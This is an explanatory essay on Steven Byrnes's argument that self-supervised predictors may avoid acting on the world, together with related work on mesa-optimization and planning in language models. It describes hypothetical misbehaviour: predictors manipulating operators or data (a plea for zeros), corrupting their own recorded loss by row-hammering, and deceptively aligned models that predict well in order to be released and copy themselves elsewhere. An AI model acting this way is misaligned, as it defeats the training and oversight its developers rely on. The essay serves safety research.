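# Steven Byrnes on whether self-supervised predictors can become dangerous

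## What Byrnes asked and how he came to it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, published the essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* on the Alignment Forum on 30 June 2021. It concerns machines that learn only by predicting data. A good enough predictor might one day supply the understanding of the world inside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across roughly the range of subjects that people can. Byrnes asked whether such a predictor might also begin to act on the world, for instance by manipulating people or seizing more computing power. He expressed "slight optimism" that it would not, provided that developers take care. He argued that a strong predictor may well search and optimize internally, but that its training does not select steps of computation for their effects on the outside world.

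### Prediction, reward and hidden goals

Self-supervised learning means hiding part of the data and training a model to fill the gap from the rest. Suppose a journal article reports how a treated cell looked under the microscope, and the training program hides the word that describes it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program then reveals the real word and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the real word would have received a higher probability. Repeating these error-reducing adjustments is called gradient descent, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 this way. Nobody has to label the text or grade the guess. Byrnes used the microscope example to argue that the model guesses better the more biology it captures, and that training keeps pushing it to improve even after it has surpassed human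 biologists.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions. If a robot moves its arm and a reward follows, training makes that movement more likely. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, an August 2019 essay, Byrnes compared what RL and self-supervised learning produce. RL shapes both a world-model (the part of a system that represents how the world works and what to expect next) and an output channel through which the system acts on the world, and it optimizes the two together. Self-supervised learning produces little more than the world-model. With self-supervised learning, developers also don't have to reward good answers to questions whose answers they may not know, which avoids the risk that the system learns to manipulate the reward.

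A predictor could still contain a goal that nobody put there. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it itself searches among options using some criterion. That criterion may differ from the objective used to train the model.

Deceptive alignment is a particularly troubling version of this. The model has a goal other than the training objective, but it represents that objective well enough to score highly on it, and it scores highly because doing so serves its own goal later. Good performance in training would then be poor evidence of what the model will do afterwards.

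### The 2019 plan for a safe oracle

Byrnes came to the question through an earlier, more ambitious idea, which he set out in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* in July 2019. He describes it as his first attempt to contribute something original to AGI safety. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes proposed training one to predict data from something like the whole internet, while keeping any notion of "me" out of its world-model. The world-model might include news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but nothing in it would identify that project as the system itself.

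To get a cure for cancer, the operators would have a program search the world-model for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The output might describe a university scientist combining two therapies, and the operators would then try the combination. Byrnes thought this approach was about as safe as an AGI could be. He thought a system could not deceive people or try to preserve itself if it didn't know it was a computation running in the physical universe, and he doubted that any amount of third-person information would give it a first-person view.

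One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but denied that anyone knew how to build it. The commenter argued that a system often predicts the world better if it represents its own effects on the world, so training might well produce the self-model that Byrnes wanted to exclude. Byrnes conceded that one of his main examples was wrong. Another commenter argued that a system could pick up dangerous habits without being aware of itself. Byrnes replied that repeating a lucky accident is very different from searching through real-world causes and effects for a route to a goal. He maintained that only the search is unusually dangerous, and he asked for a scenario that would prove him wrong. The commenter offered a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros. It happens to get through a security hole into other memory, then onto the network, and does enormous damage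 without representing the outside world at all. The commenter admitted that this story required a lot of luck. Byrnes's 2021 argument grew more out of the distinction he drew here than out of the original proposal.

By 7 August, when he published *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes had decided that self-unawareness was unnecessary and might even do harm, since a system may need to know how it came to believe something. He now relied on four constraints. He believed that an AGI built entirely by self-supervised learning under them would be safe in the narrow sense that it would not use its world-model to plan towards real-world consequences.

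The system would only answer questions. It would send no emails and control no machinery, which removes the direct ways it could act. Byrnes also gave political reasons for this restriction in a companion essay, *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He argued that outside auditors might be able to check a rule that AGIs may only put pixels on a screen, whereas a rule about how much an acting system may do would be blurry. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into a free-roaming agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. One commenter objected that the distinction is less clear, because changing pixels also changes voltages in the machine and the brain of whoever reads the screen. Byrnes answered that he was assuming a safe oracle could be built and asking only whether it would be worth having. The rule limits what the system may do, but making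 its answers safe requires something else.

Byrnes would accept counterfactual questions that do not refer to the oracle itself, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if the world contained no AGIs. He wanted to avoid self-fulfilling prophecies. An oracle that forecasts the actual future is also forecasting the effects of its own forecast, and some forecasts come true because people hear them. In a world without AGIs, there is no oracle to have that influence. He also expected the answers to stay close to what human researchers might plausibly look for. If asked how people would cure Alzheimer's disease, the oracle should describe a treatment that works and that people would want, not a technicality that satisfies the word "cure".

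Before training began, developers would decide what data to use, which parts to hide and in what order to present everything. After training, they would freeze the model, and it could not request more data, ask follow-up questions or run simulations. The fear was that a system rewarded for accuracy would try to get easier data, in the extreme case by threatening its operators until they fed it files full of zeros.

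Byrnes replied that after a bad guess, gradient descent edits the model so that it would have done better on that same guess. Such an edit doesn't favor a scheme for making later files easier to predict, and if the model hit on one by chance, further training would be as likely to discard it as to keep it. The scheme could not succeed anyway, because the data was already fixed. Byrnes became less sure of this reasoning within two weeks, when he wrote *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which works through some ways it could fail.

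Developers would ask questions through the system's existing prediction interface, building a wrapper around its ability to fill gaps rather than cutting a new channel into the world-model. Byrnes gave no separate reason for this. The most likely reason is his remark that in self-supervised learning the useful output plays no part in training, so nothing shapes the answers for their effects. If developers added a new channel and trained it on results, that training could shape the answers for their effects.

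A drawback of the wrapper is that a gap-filler predicts what a fallible author would write, whether or not it is true. Byrnes suggested attaching a special tag to the most insightful journal articles and then putting the same tag on the question. A commenter worried that finding an unknown cure would take a long search, which could turn up surprising and harmful solutions. Byrnes agreed that search would be everywhere in future self-supervised systems but did not think that search alone made them dangerous. He still held that view in 2021.

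He presented all this as brainstorming, and said that some of the constraints were surely too strict and that others might be missing.

### Why he dropped the plan, and why the question returned

Byrnes gave up on the oracle mainly because he stopped believing it would be capable enough. He thought a purely predictive system like GPT-3 could produce the kind of answer that simply comes to mind, but harder problems require a system to break the task into parts, try several approaches and abandon dead ends. Learning to do this well seemed to him rather like learning to win a video game, which is a job for RL. The safety of an oracle without RL would matter little if the oracle could neither help solve the alignment problem nor satisfy people enough to keep them from building something stronger. He noted that others disagreed.

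The question came back because a system that uses RL may still contain a part that does not. In *My AGI Threat Model*, from March 2021, Byrnes set out the kind of AGI he considered most likely, partly because he believed that the human brain works in much the same way. It has three learning components:

| Component | What it does | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| World-model | Predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a plan | From errors in its predictions |
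| Value function | Judges how desirable a thought, plan or outcome is | From reward signals |
| Planner | Proposes plans and actions | Through RL, guided by the value function |

Suppose the value function rates "inventing a better microscope" highly. The planner looks for ways to do this, and the world-model predicts where each would lead. If a smaller laser would make the microscope possible, the value function has to start rating "inventing a smaller laser" highly too, so that the planner will pursue the laser as a goal in itself. The value function can only rate concepts that the world-model already contains, so as the world-model learns new concepts, the system gains new things to pursue. Byrnes assumed that all the components would keep learning while the system was in use.

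The developers write separate code that provides the rewards, and he expected the trouble to start there. The code might give a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, or whenever a person presses a button. Many different value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce the same rewards if every lie in training was caught. The system may also credit the wrong cause for a reward, or reinterpret its goals as its understanding of the world changes. A system that understands its own motivations also has reason to protect them from further editing, much as a person puts a phone across the room to avoid checking it.

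In the comments, a reader pointed out that a value function is supposed to differ from the reward function, because it estimates future rewards. Byrnes accepted the correction. The correction doesn't undermine his argument, because the lying example is about a value function that has learned to estimate the wrong thing.

In this design, the world-model is the only component that learns from prediction error alone. Byrnes compared it to the parts of the human neocortex outside the frontal lobes, which predict sensory input. He wrote that RL is for making decisions, which the world-model is not supposed to do. He wanted an argument that it would only build a better and better model of the world. Without such an argument, developers might get the value function right and still have a dangerous system, because the danger could come from the world-model.

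Byrnes thought that even a proof that the world-model was harmless would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole AGI was. He expected the whole AGI to be dangerously misaligned by default, so *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* is not a case for the safety of AGI. He saw the value function as the urgent problem, and the essay felt to him like an annoying tangent from it.

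Byrnes's confidence also depended on how the predictor was built. He tried to write without assuming any particular architecture, so he had to allow for a deep neural network, where numbers pass through many layers of learned weights. With 200 layers, he remarked, who knows what is being calculated in the hundredth? But he really had in mind something closer to a probabilistic graphical model, a network whose nodes stand for variables and whose links record how the probability of one depends on another. It makes predictions by passing updated probabilities along the links. He thought such a model was less likely to contain hidden, unintended calculations, especially with the rest of the AGI constantly inspecting the nodes and attaching values to them, and he was much more optimistic about that case. He had no proof for deep networks, the kind used in today's language models, and said he had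 not thought the matter through very carefully.

Byrnes began his argument with three training practices that he considered easy wins: train the predictor on data that were already settled when it made its guess, adjust its weights by backpropagation rather than trial and error, and do not secretly act on its internal predictions. He then distinguished computation that stays within the intended algorithm from computation that happens because of its anticipated effects outside it. He argued that developers should worry about the second kind, whether or not the predictor contains a mesa-optimizer. Two hard problems remained. Outward-directed computation might arise in a system that nobody trained to do it, or it might come from an agent that the predictor simulates while predicting what that agent will do.

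## When training rewards a predictor for changing the world

A predictor can reduce its error by understanding the world better or by changing the world to better match its predictions. Byrnes chose his three practices so that training would reward only better understanding.

### Guessing what is already settled

Suppose a newspaper publishes a machine's forecast that a bank will fail. Depositors read it and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. If the developers then train the machine on this outcome, they reward a forecast that made itself true. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who discussed Byrnes's essay with him at length, had explored this danger in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), a story about a general-purpose prediction machine and its builders.

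Byrnes's remedy is to train the predictor to guess things that have already happened, which he calls postdictive learning. GPT-3 learned this way. The words it had to guess had already been written, probably years before, so its guesses could not change them.

For contrast, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a passenger who boards a train at 8:00 and expects it to arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00. It arrives at 9:15. To learn from the forecast itself, he would have to put himself back in his 8:00 state of mind and ask what he should have thought differently. Byrnes believes that few people besides unusually careful forecasters and investors do this, because brains don't store snapshots of earlier beliefs. The passenger can't affect when the train arrives, but a forecaster who could affect the outcome might learn to do so from this kind of training.

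A system trained on settled data can still become good at forecasting. Byrnes gives the example of driving to the grocery store to buy bread and finding a sign that says "CLOSED". The sign contradicts both a guess about what the driver was about to see and the plan the driver had followed for the whole drive. By correcting both, a learner gradually picks up patterns that last for minutes or months.

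One commenter objected to the word "postdiction". Byrnes had described opening a package, expecting a book and finding a screwdriver. He called the expectation a postdiction because light from the screwdriver had already reached the eye. The commenter replied that the part of the brain expecting a book had not yet received that signal, so for that part this was an ordinary prediction. Byrnes answered that he was asking whether the answer was already fixed when the guess was formed, since that determines whether the guess can be self-fulfilling. The commenter accepted the idea in that sense.

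Developers can give forecasts the same protection. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only on forecasts that nobody has read. Byrnes thought postdiction might be safer still, because an unread forecast could influence the world through a channel the developers had overlooked.

### Following the equations instead of the recorded score

Even when the data is fixed, a model might interfere with the computer that scores it. Row-hammering corrupts memory by accessing one row of cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. A model could conceivably use it to change the number that records its own error.

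Byrnes explained in the comments why backpropagation gives some protection. For a model with weights θ, the nominal loss f(θ) is the error according to the program's equations, and F(θ) is the number the machine records. The two differ only when running the model causes a memory fault that corrupts the record. Backpropagation calculates the slope of f because it works through the equations step by step, and none of them describes the fault.

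Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and a nominal loss of f(θ) = (θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = 2. When θ is between 5 and 5.1, the model corrupts memory and the machine records F = −100. If training reaches θ = 5.05, backpropagation still uses the slope of f, which is 2 × (5.05 − 2) = 6.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step subtracts 0.61 and moves θ to 4.44. This is outside the corrupted region, and further steps continue towards 2.

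Trial and error would change θ a little and keep the change only if the recorded loss fell. Every move out of the region raises the recorded loss from −100 to zero or more, so θ stays where it is. Numerical differentiation, which nudges each weight and reruns the model to see how the loss changes, also gets stuck because the recorded loss is flat inside the region. Developers also have a practical reason to avoid it, since finding the slope for a million weights takes 1,000,001 runs, while backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

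A model could still corrupt memory by accident, but training would not tend to preserve or refine the habit. Byrnes acknowledged that corruption could also spoil the calculation of the slope, but he thought it unlikely to do so in a way that preserved the fault and then made it more reliable. The protection also disappears wherever people select on recorded scores. Developers who train several models and keep the one with the lowest recorded loss are doing trial and error on F, and reinforcement learning works from recorded rewards.

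Backpropagation also doesn't help if a guess changes the data, because the machine records the loss correctly but the world has changed to match the guess.

### Acting on a predictor's private guesses

Byrnes illustrated this with a learner that watches a stock ticker while people secretly read its expectations. When it keeps expecting a price to rise, they decide the stock is cheap and buy it, which drives the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks.

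Suppose the learner predicts that 50 of 100 stocks will rise and the other 50 will fall. The observers buy the first 50, and all of them rise. Of the other 50, 25 rise anyway. All of the learner's "up" predictions were right but only half of its "down" predictions were, so training pushes it towards predicting "up". The observers then buy more stocks, and more prices rise. If the learner eventually predicts "up" for all 100, all 100 rise and it makes no errors. It understands the market no better than before, and it never planned to move prices.

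The learner in this example doesn't need to know that it exists. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a later contribution to the Predict-O-Matic discussion, makes the related point that a predictor with only a coarse picture of itself could be led to self-fulfilling prophecies merely by believing that extremely good predictors exist.

Byrnes could not think of a catastrophe from the stock example that didn't sound far-fetched, but he considered the drift probably dangerous and almost certainly unwanted. He offered three ways to avoid it:

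- Leave the predictor alone while it learns, then switch learning off for good and study what it knows.
- Read its expectations, but don't act on them in any way that could affect its later data.
- Read them and act on them, but give the predictor that information too, so that it can learn that the price rose because people saw its expectations and bought the stock.

Byrnes thought his own AGI design would mostly follow the last of these, because the world-model has access to the plans and actions that its predictions inform. He added that people monitoring the system for safety should keep what they learn out of its data. Telling the predictor about the loop is not a complete solution, since it may model the loop incorrectly early in training. One reader doubted that this practice was an "easy win", because it only avoids a mistake that developers would otherwise make themselves. That seems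 fair, but developers who read a model's internal states to check its safety could make the mistake without noticing.

### The 2019 worry about manipulative answers

Byrnes had already considered a loop that developers might build on purpose. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, published on 20 August 2019, he defined an interactive environment as one in which a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. He imagined asking a predictor to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is [blank]" and then feeding it journal articles about whatever material it named.

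Suppose a predictor is choosing between "pyrite" and "hematite" as the next word, and it has learned that articles about pyrite tend to be confusing while articles about hematite are clear. A system that looks for the most coherent text overall might answer "hematite" because the text that follows would make more sense. It would be choosing its answer partly for the effect on its future data, even though training rewarded it only for predicting the next word.

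In a stranger example, nobody intends to create a loop. The system has to continue a sentence about a new European Union law, and "corn subsidies" is plausible. But the system also predicts that someone is probably watching, and that writing "Help I'm trapped in a GPU!" and asking for zeros would probably make its later input a long run of zeros. The plea is an unlikely continuation, but the zeros would be very easy to predict, so the plea could score higher than "corn subsidies" if the system scores the whole sequence together.

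A commenter called interstice gave the same answer Byrnes had given in his 7 August essay, that gradient descent corrects each guess only against the word that actually appears. A plea for zeros is a bad guess at that word, so training makes it less likely, even if it would have made the later words easier to predict. Training doesn't search for the set of guesses that would be most accurate overall. When guesses do influence the data, training may settle on guesses that confirm themselves, as in the stock example, but only on the first such set it reaches.

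For the solar cell, interstice recommended sampling answers in proportion to their probability instead of picking the most likely complete text. Suppose the model gives pyrite a 90% chance and hematite a 10% chance. If 500 equally likely articles could follow pyrite, each complete pyrite text has a probability of 0.18%. If only one article could follow hematite, that complete text has a probability of 10%. A search for the most likely complete text would therefore return hematite, while sampling would return pyrite nine times out of ten.

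Byrnes added a note to the essay conceding that expecting a confusing article to follow is not a logical reason to doubt the answer "pyrite". If the answer causes the article, the system should instead raise its estimate of seeing a confusing article. But he expected a practical AGI to rely on rules of thumb and sometimes revise the wrong belief. He also accepted that gradient descent does not reward manipulation as such, but he still feared that manipulation could emerge as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere and guessing where a text is heading.

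He thought developers could deal with deliberate loops, for example by choosing the data in advance or by restoring the network to an earlier state between its answer and the articles that followed. He was more worried about a system that worked out from general knowledge that it was an AI and that people might be watching it. He thought it was impossible to remove everything about AI from its training data.

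By 2021 Byrnes had become much less concerned. In 2019 he had wanted an "iron-clad guarantee" against incentives to manipulate, which a single exception would rule out. Now he saw the solar-cell mistake as an ordinary reasoning error that a system would gradually stop making as it learned to check its own thinking. This is plausible when the data is fixed, because reasoning backwards from consequences produces bad guesses and training corrects them. In a loop like the stock example, the bad guess may come true, in which case training would not correct it.

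### Planning ahead within a text

Interstice's argument needs a qualification for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at each word of a text. Through its attention mechanism, it uses the hidden states from earlier words in its computation at later ones. During training, an error at a later word can therefore change how the model computes at an earlier word.

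In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) set out the mathematics. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at word j, and θᵢ the weights as the model uses them at word i. The training signal adds up the slopes of ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ for every j from i onwards. The terms with j greater than i reward the model for preparing something at word i that it will only need later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching and contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the information most useful for the current word happens to help with later words too.

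To tell the two apart, they trained models with the later terms removed, which they call myopic training. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models almost solved it. On natural text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier words. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

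Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models learned grammar about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter for broader properties, such as a passage's position in the story. In the larger model Gemma 2, the features most useful for predicting future words tended to involve the least pre-caching, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. So a model can carry information about later words without having computed it to help predict them.

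Other experiments test whether models plan towards a particular word. In 2019 Byrnes noted that a model cannot choose between "a" and "an" after "I bought" without some idea of the word that will follow the article. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an", and they found features representing "accountant" inside it. Switching such features off made models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them corrected many of the models' mistakes. The smallest models always chose "a".

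Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the same choice between "a" and "an" with invented words. They varied only the part of each word's internal representation that encodes whether the word begins with a vowel sound. This shifted three small models between the two articles, although none had been trained on the words. The models predicted the word after the article and used its sound to choose the article.

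Evidence of longer plans is less consistent. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a possible rhyme at the line break, before it writes the next line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts their test on 25 poems, in which inserting a different word's features at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. Jacopin's own tests on open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters found no such plan. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

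Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Replacing the hidden state redirected Gemma's rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with.

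This is why reading a future word out of a hidden state does not prove that the model planned it. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the state may just describe the situation, or that the tool used to read it may have learned to work out the answer itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task matters too. Models trained on artificial grammars looked mainly a few words ahead, while models trained to find paths carried more information about distant steps.

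The experiments suggest that models plan a short way ahead, that this planning grows with scale, and that some models make longer plans. They are weaker evidence of what prediction alone produces, because the models studied by Hanna and Ameisen and by Kim and Lee had also been trained to follow instructions. All of the models are weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

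Even a long plan of this kind differs from manipulating the data. When a model in training prepares for "accountant", that word is already in the text. If the model wrongly guesses "a", the training program still supplies "an". Training can reinforce this preparation because later computation can read the earlier hidden state, and backpropagation follows that connection. No equation in the model connects its guess to the next word of the document. The model can therefore learn to prepare for a word, but training doesn't reward it for trying to change which word comes next.

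That separation ends when developers train a model on text it has written itself. An early choice then determines what the model has to continue, and a reward at the end can reinforce the choice that led to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because a model that plans badly has to continue from the text that results.

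## Whether goals inside the predictor could be dangerous

Byrnes's three practices remove rewards for changing the world, but a predictor might still develop a goal that nobody rewarded. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* approaches this problem by examining why a computation takes the steps it does.

### Steps taken for their outside effects

Each step of a running algorithm has two kinds of consequences. Within-universe consequences happen entirely inside the intended algorithm, meaning the algorithm as it runs without hardware errors. They would be the same if the computer worked on encrypted data in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Fourth-wall-breaking consequences pass through something outside the algorithm, such as a person reading the screen. The physical effects of a chip's transistors on one another don't count as fourth-wall-breaking, because they are how the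 machine carries out the algorithm.

Byrnes calls processing "fourth-wall-breaking" if any step is more likely to happen because of its anticipated effects outside, and "within-universe" if none is. One commenter could not imagine a step with no outside effects. Byrnes answered that those effects matter only if they help explain why the step is there. For example, a butterfly flapping its wings in Mexico may cause a tornado in Kansas, but the tornado doesn't explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

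The word "anticipated" covers more than explicit forecasts. Suppose a physical robot learns by RL without a model of the world. It makes a random movement, receives a reward and becomes more likely to move that way again. The second time, it moves partly because of what the movement does in the world, so Byrnes counts this as fourth-wall-breaking. He counts a simulated robot running the same kind of algorithm as within-universe, because its surroundings and rewards are part of the program. Row-hammering counts as fourth-wall-breaking unless it happens by accident and the system doesn't then repeat it more often than chance.

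Byrnes also imagines showing a predictor its own activations, the numbers it computes internally. The developers record them while it processes one video frame and add them to what it must predict at the next frame. The predictor would probably learn some of its own patterns and keep mispredicting others. As long as it only predicts, this is within-universe processing, even though the predictor is in a sense self-aware. If it starts producing certain activations because they will be easier to predict later, it breaks the fourth wall.

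This last judgment is hard to reconcile with the bunker test, because the copied activations never leave the computer. Byrnes seems to place the predictor's future targets outside the algorithm, although he places the simulated robot's whole world inside it. The definition therefore depends on where the algorithm's boundary is drawn. This matters little for the dangers he cares most about, manipulating people and seizing other computers, because both fall outside any reasonable boundary.

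In Byrnes's strangest example, our universe is a simulation, and anyone who acts to influence whoever is running it is doing fourth-wall-breaking processing, even if the attempt fails.

### Internal search that serves prediction

Byrnes expected good predictors to optimize. He therefore thought it more promising to argue that a predictor is safe because it does no fourth-wall-breaking processing than to argue that it is safe because it does not optimize anything.

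Byrnes's argument depends on which behaviors training rewards. He explained in the comments that he means behaviors where doing a little improves the score and doing more improves it further. Planning ahead often works this way in RL. If a network contains a crude planner that earns slightly more reward, gradient descent will probably refine it into a good planner, which is dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

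Training a model to predict also favors internal search. A predictor might consider several ways of processing a passage, rate them by some criterion and use the highest-rated one, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. If the criterion were an imperfect substitute for accuracy, the predictor would make bad guesses on unfamiliar data until gradient descent corrected it. Byrnes calls this a capability problem, not a safety problem. The correction requires continued training, which his AGI design includes. If developers freeze the model, its flaws remain and can hurt people who rely on its predictions, but the model is not working against them.

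Byrnes thought the danger was that a predictor might act to manipulate the world. He argued that prediction doesn't reward processing aimed at such manipulation, and that an AGI doesn't need its predictor to do this processing. He therefore thought developers had a better chance of ruling it out than of ruling out mesa-optimizers, which are both rewarded and useful. He warned that the lack of reward doesn't guarantee the processing will be absent, because developers may misjudge what helps a model predict, and a simple enough behavior can appear by chance.

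Later experiments found this harmless kind of optimizer in small networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences of number lists. In the simplest task, a hidden matrix turned each list into the next. The researchers drew a new matrix for every sequence, so a network had to infer the rule from the sequence itself instead of memorizing it.

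A one-number version shows what the networks learned. Suppose the sequence so far is 8, 4, 2, and the rule is to multiply by some number Φ. The squared-error loss on the steps already seen is

L(Φ) = ½(4 − 8Φ)² + ½(2 − 4Φ)².

At Φ = 0 the slope is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/80 moves Φ to 0.5, so the prediction for the next number is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can perform this kind of step while processing a sequence, without changing the network's weights. When they trained single-layer networks only to predict, the networks learned almost exactly this procedure. Deeper networks performed about as well as a procedure with one optimization step per layer.

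The same networks also provide a small example of a flawed search. They had learned to pair each item with the one after it, which is the right way to fit a continuous sequence. When the researchers gave them a series of separate questions and answers, the networks paired each question with its answer, but also each answer with the next question. These false pairs made their predictions worse, and the error rose briefly before it began to fall. The predictions improved considerably when the researchers trained a special separator to place between the examples. The flaw made the networks less accurate, as Byrnes expected, and created no incentive for them to affect anything outside themselves.

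Von Oswald and colleagues called their result a toy model of mesa-optimization, and it may not describe full-sized language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared putting examples in LLaMa-7B's prompt with running gradient descent on them. The model's outputs changed differently in each case, so the researchers concluded that the equivalence of the two methods remained an open hypothesis.

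Byrnes also predicted that people would deliberately build optimizers into world-models. *MesaNet* (2025) reports language models with a layer designed to solve a small optimization problem as they process text. A hybrid design with this layer predicted text better than the alternatives on most benchmarks, at every model size tested. Optimization can therefore help with prediction, whether or not ordinary language models learn it by themselves. In both the toy networks and the purpose-built layer, the optimizer improves its fit to the sequence it is processing.

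### The exchange with Hubinger

In the comments, Evan Hubinger objected that Byrnes had left out deceptive alignment. A deceptive model could have almost any goal and still predict well during training. Hubinger also argued that deception doesn't have to break the fourth wall, because it improves the training score through the model's ordinary outputs.

Byrnes replied that his argument had two premises:

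1. Under suitable conditions, training a predictor produces a model that does only within-universe processing. He called this a low-confidence hunch.
2. A model that does only within-universe processing is not dangerous. He was much more confident of this.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Suppose a model predicts well so that its developers will release it and it can then copy itself onto other computers. It makes its predictions partly because of what the developers will do, so it is breaking the fourth wall. Such a model would be a counterexample to premise 1, and premise 2 would not apply to it. Premise 2 allows only for harm that played no part in producing the output, such as a freak accident or a person misusing an honest prediction.

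Uncertainty about what counts as part of the algorithm complicates this slightly. If the algorithm includes the program that adjusts the weights, a model could choose outputs that protect its weights and still be doing within-universe processing. But if it protects them to achieve something in the outside world later, it is breaking the fourth wall. The argument therefore depends on premise 1.

Hubinger first replied that a model may try to affect the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He expected deceptive models mainly because they might be simple, which would let gradient descent find them without rewarding deception. Byrnes answered that premise 2 concerns what happens inside the finished model, however training arrived at it. A weight might be 1.2345 both because that value belongs to the highest-scoring model and because it helps the model exploit a memory fault.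 On a chip without the fault, the weight would have a different value. The second explanation means that the model breaks the fourth wall, even if the first is also true.

Hubinger accepted this and turned to premise 1. Byrnes had argued that training would not produce fourth-wall-breaking processing because nothing rewards it. If simplicity favors such processing, it could appear anyway.

Byrnes found that plausible for a robot that manufactures widgets. The robot has to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers and repair itself, so it needs to plan in the real world. The simplest successful model might combine that ability with a very simple goal, such as turning all of its camera's pixels white. It would make widgets well because doing so helped it reach that goal. A predictor doesn't have to run a factory, so Byrnes expected that a model that could not plan in the real world would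 predict equally well and be simpler.

He then raised an objection to his own reply. Planning might come automatically with abilities that prediction does require, such as modeling the world and searching among strategies, rather than being a separate part that makes a model more complex. Byrnes was inclined to doubt this but wasn't very certain. The exchange ended with Hubinger saying that the objection Byrnes had raised was basically his own.

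In the widget factory example, a predictor continuing a manager's account of a parts shortage may have to work out what a competent manager would do next. That would take something like the ability to plan. Hubinger's scenario also requires the predictor to have a goal of its own and to use that ability to pursue it. Learning to predict might produce the ability to plan without producing such a goal.

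Hanna and Ameisen think that even the modest planning a model does within a text is demanding, because the model must represent the word it is aiming for and work backwards to the words that should lead up to it. In their experiments, they found different mechanisms for choosing between "a" and "an" and for completing rhymes. They suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their error.

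In one test, Ma and Rui altered features at the end of a poem's first line to push Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyming word did not make that rhyme any easier to reach. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the word eight places ahead from a model's hidden state no better than from word frequencies alone.

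These results slightly support Byrnes's view, but planning a line of verse is very different from planning in the real world, and models plan more as they get larger.

Hubinger has since moved much closer to Byrnes's conclusion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treated language models as predictive models of the world, and Hubinger was already arguing that year that purely predictive training probably made hidden goals easy to avoid. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pre-training alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024, because prediction had continued to produce "a predictor, not an agent" as models grew. This is some evidence for premise 1, but weaker evidence against deception, since a successful deceiver would also look like a good predictor.

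### Outward-looking processing without a reward

Byrnes listed the spontaneous appearance of fourth-wall-breaking processing as his first hard problem. He would have liked a strict barrier against it, like the gap David Hume saw between statements about what is and what ought to be. He became convinced that there is none because some people, without having been trained to, try to influence whoever might be running our universe as a simulation. If we do live in a simulation, whoever runs it would see a vast amount of within-universe processing and, occasionally, someone trying to reach out of it.

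He thought the step was easy for people because they already choose actions for their consequences and doubt their picture of the world, so they only have to add another level to that picture. A predictor might face a larger leap because it doesn't need the idea that its processing steps affect anything beyond the algorithm. Byrnes could find nothing in gradient descent or in the subject matter that would push it towards that idea, and he didn't think random noise would produce it. He admitted that this argument was not rigorous.

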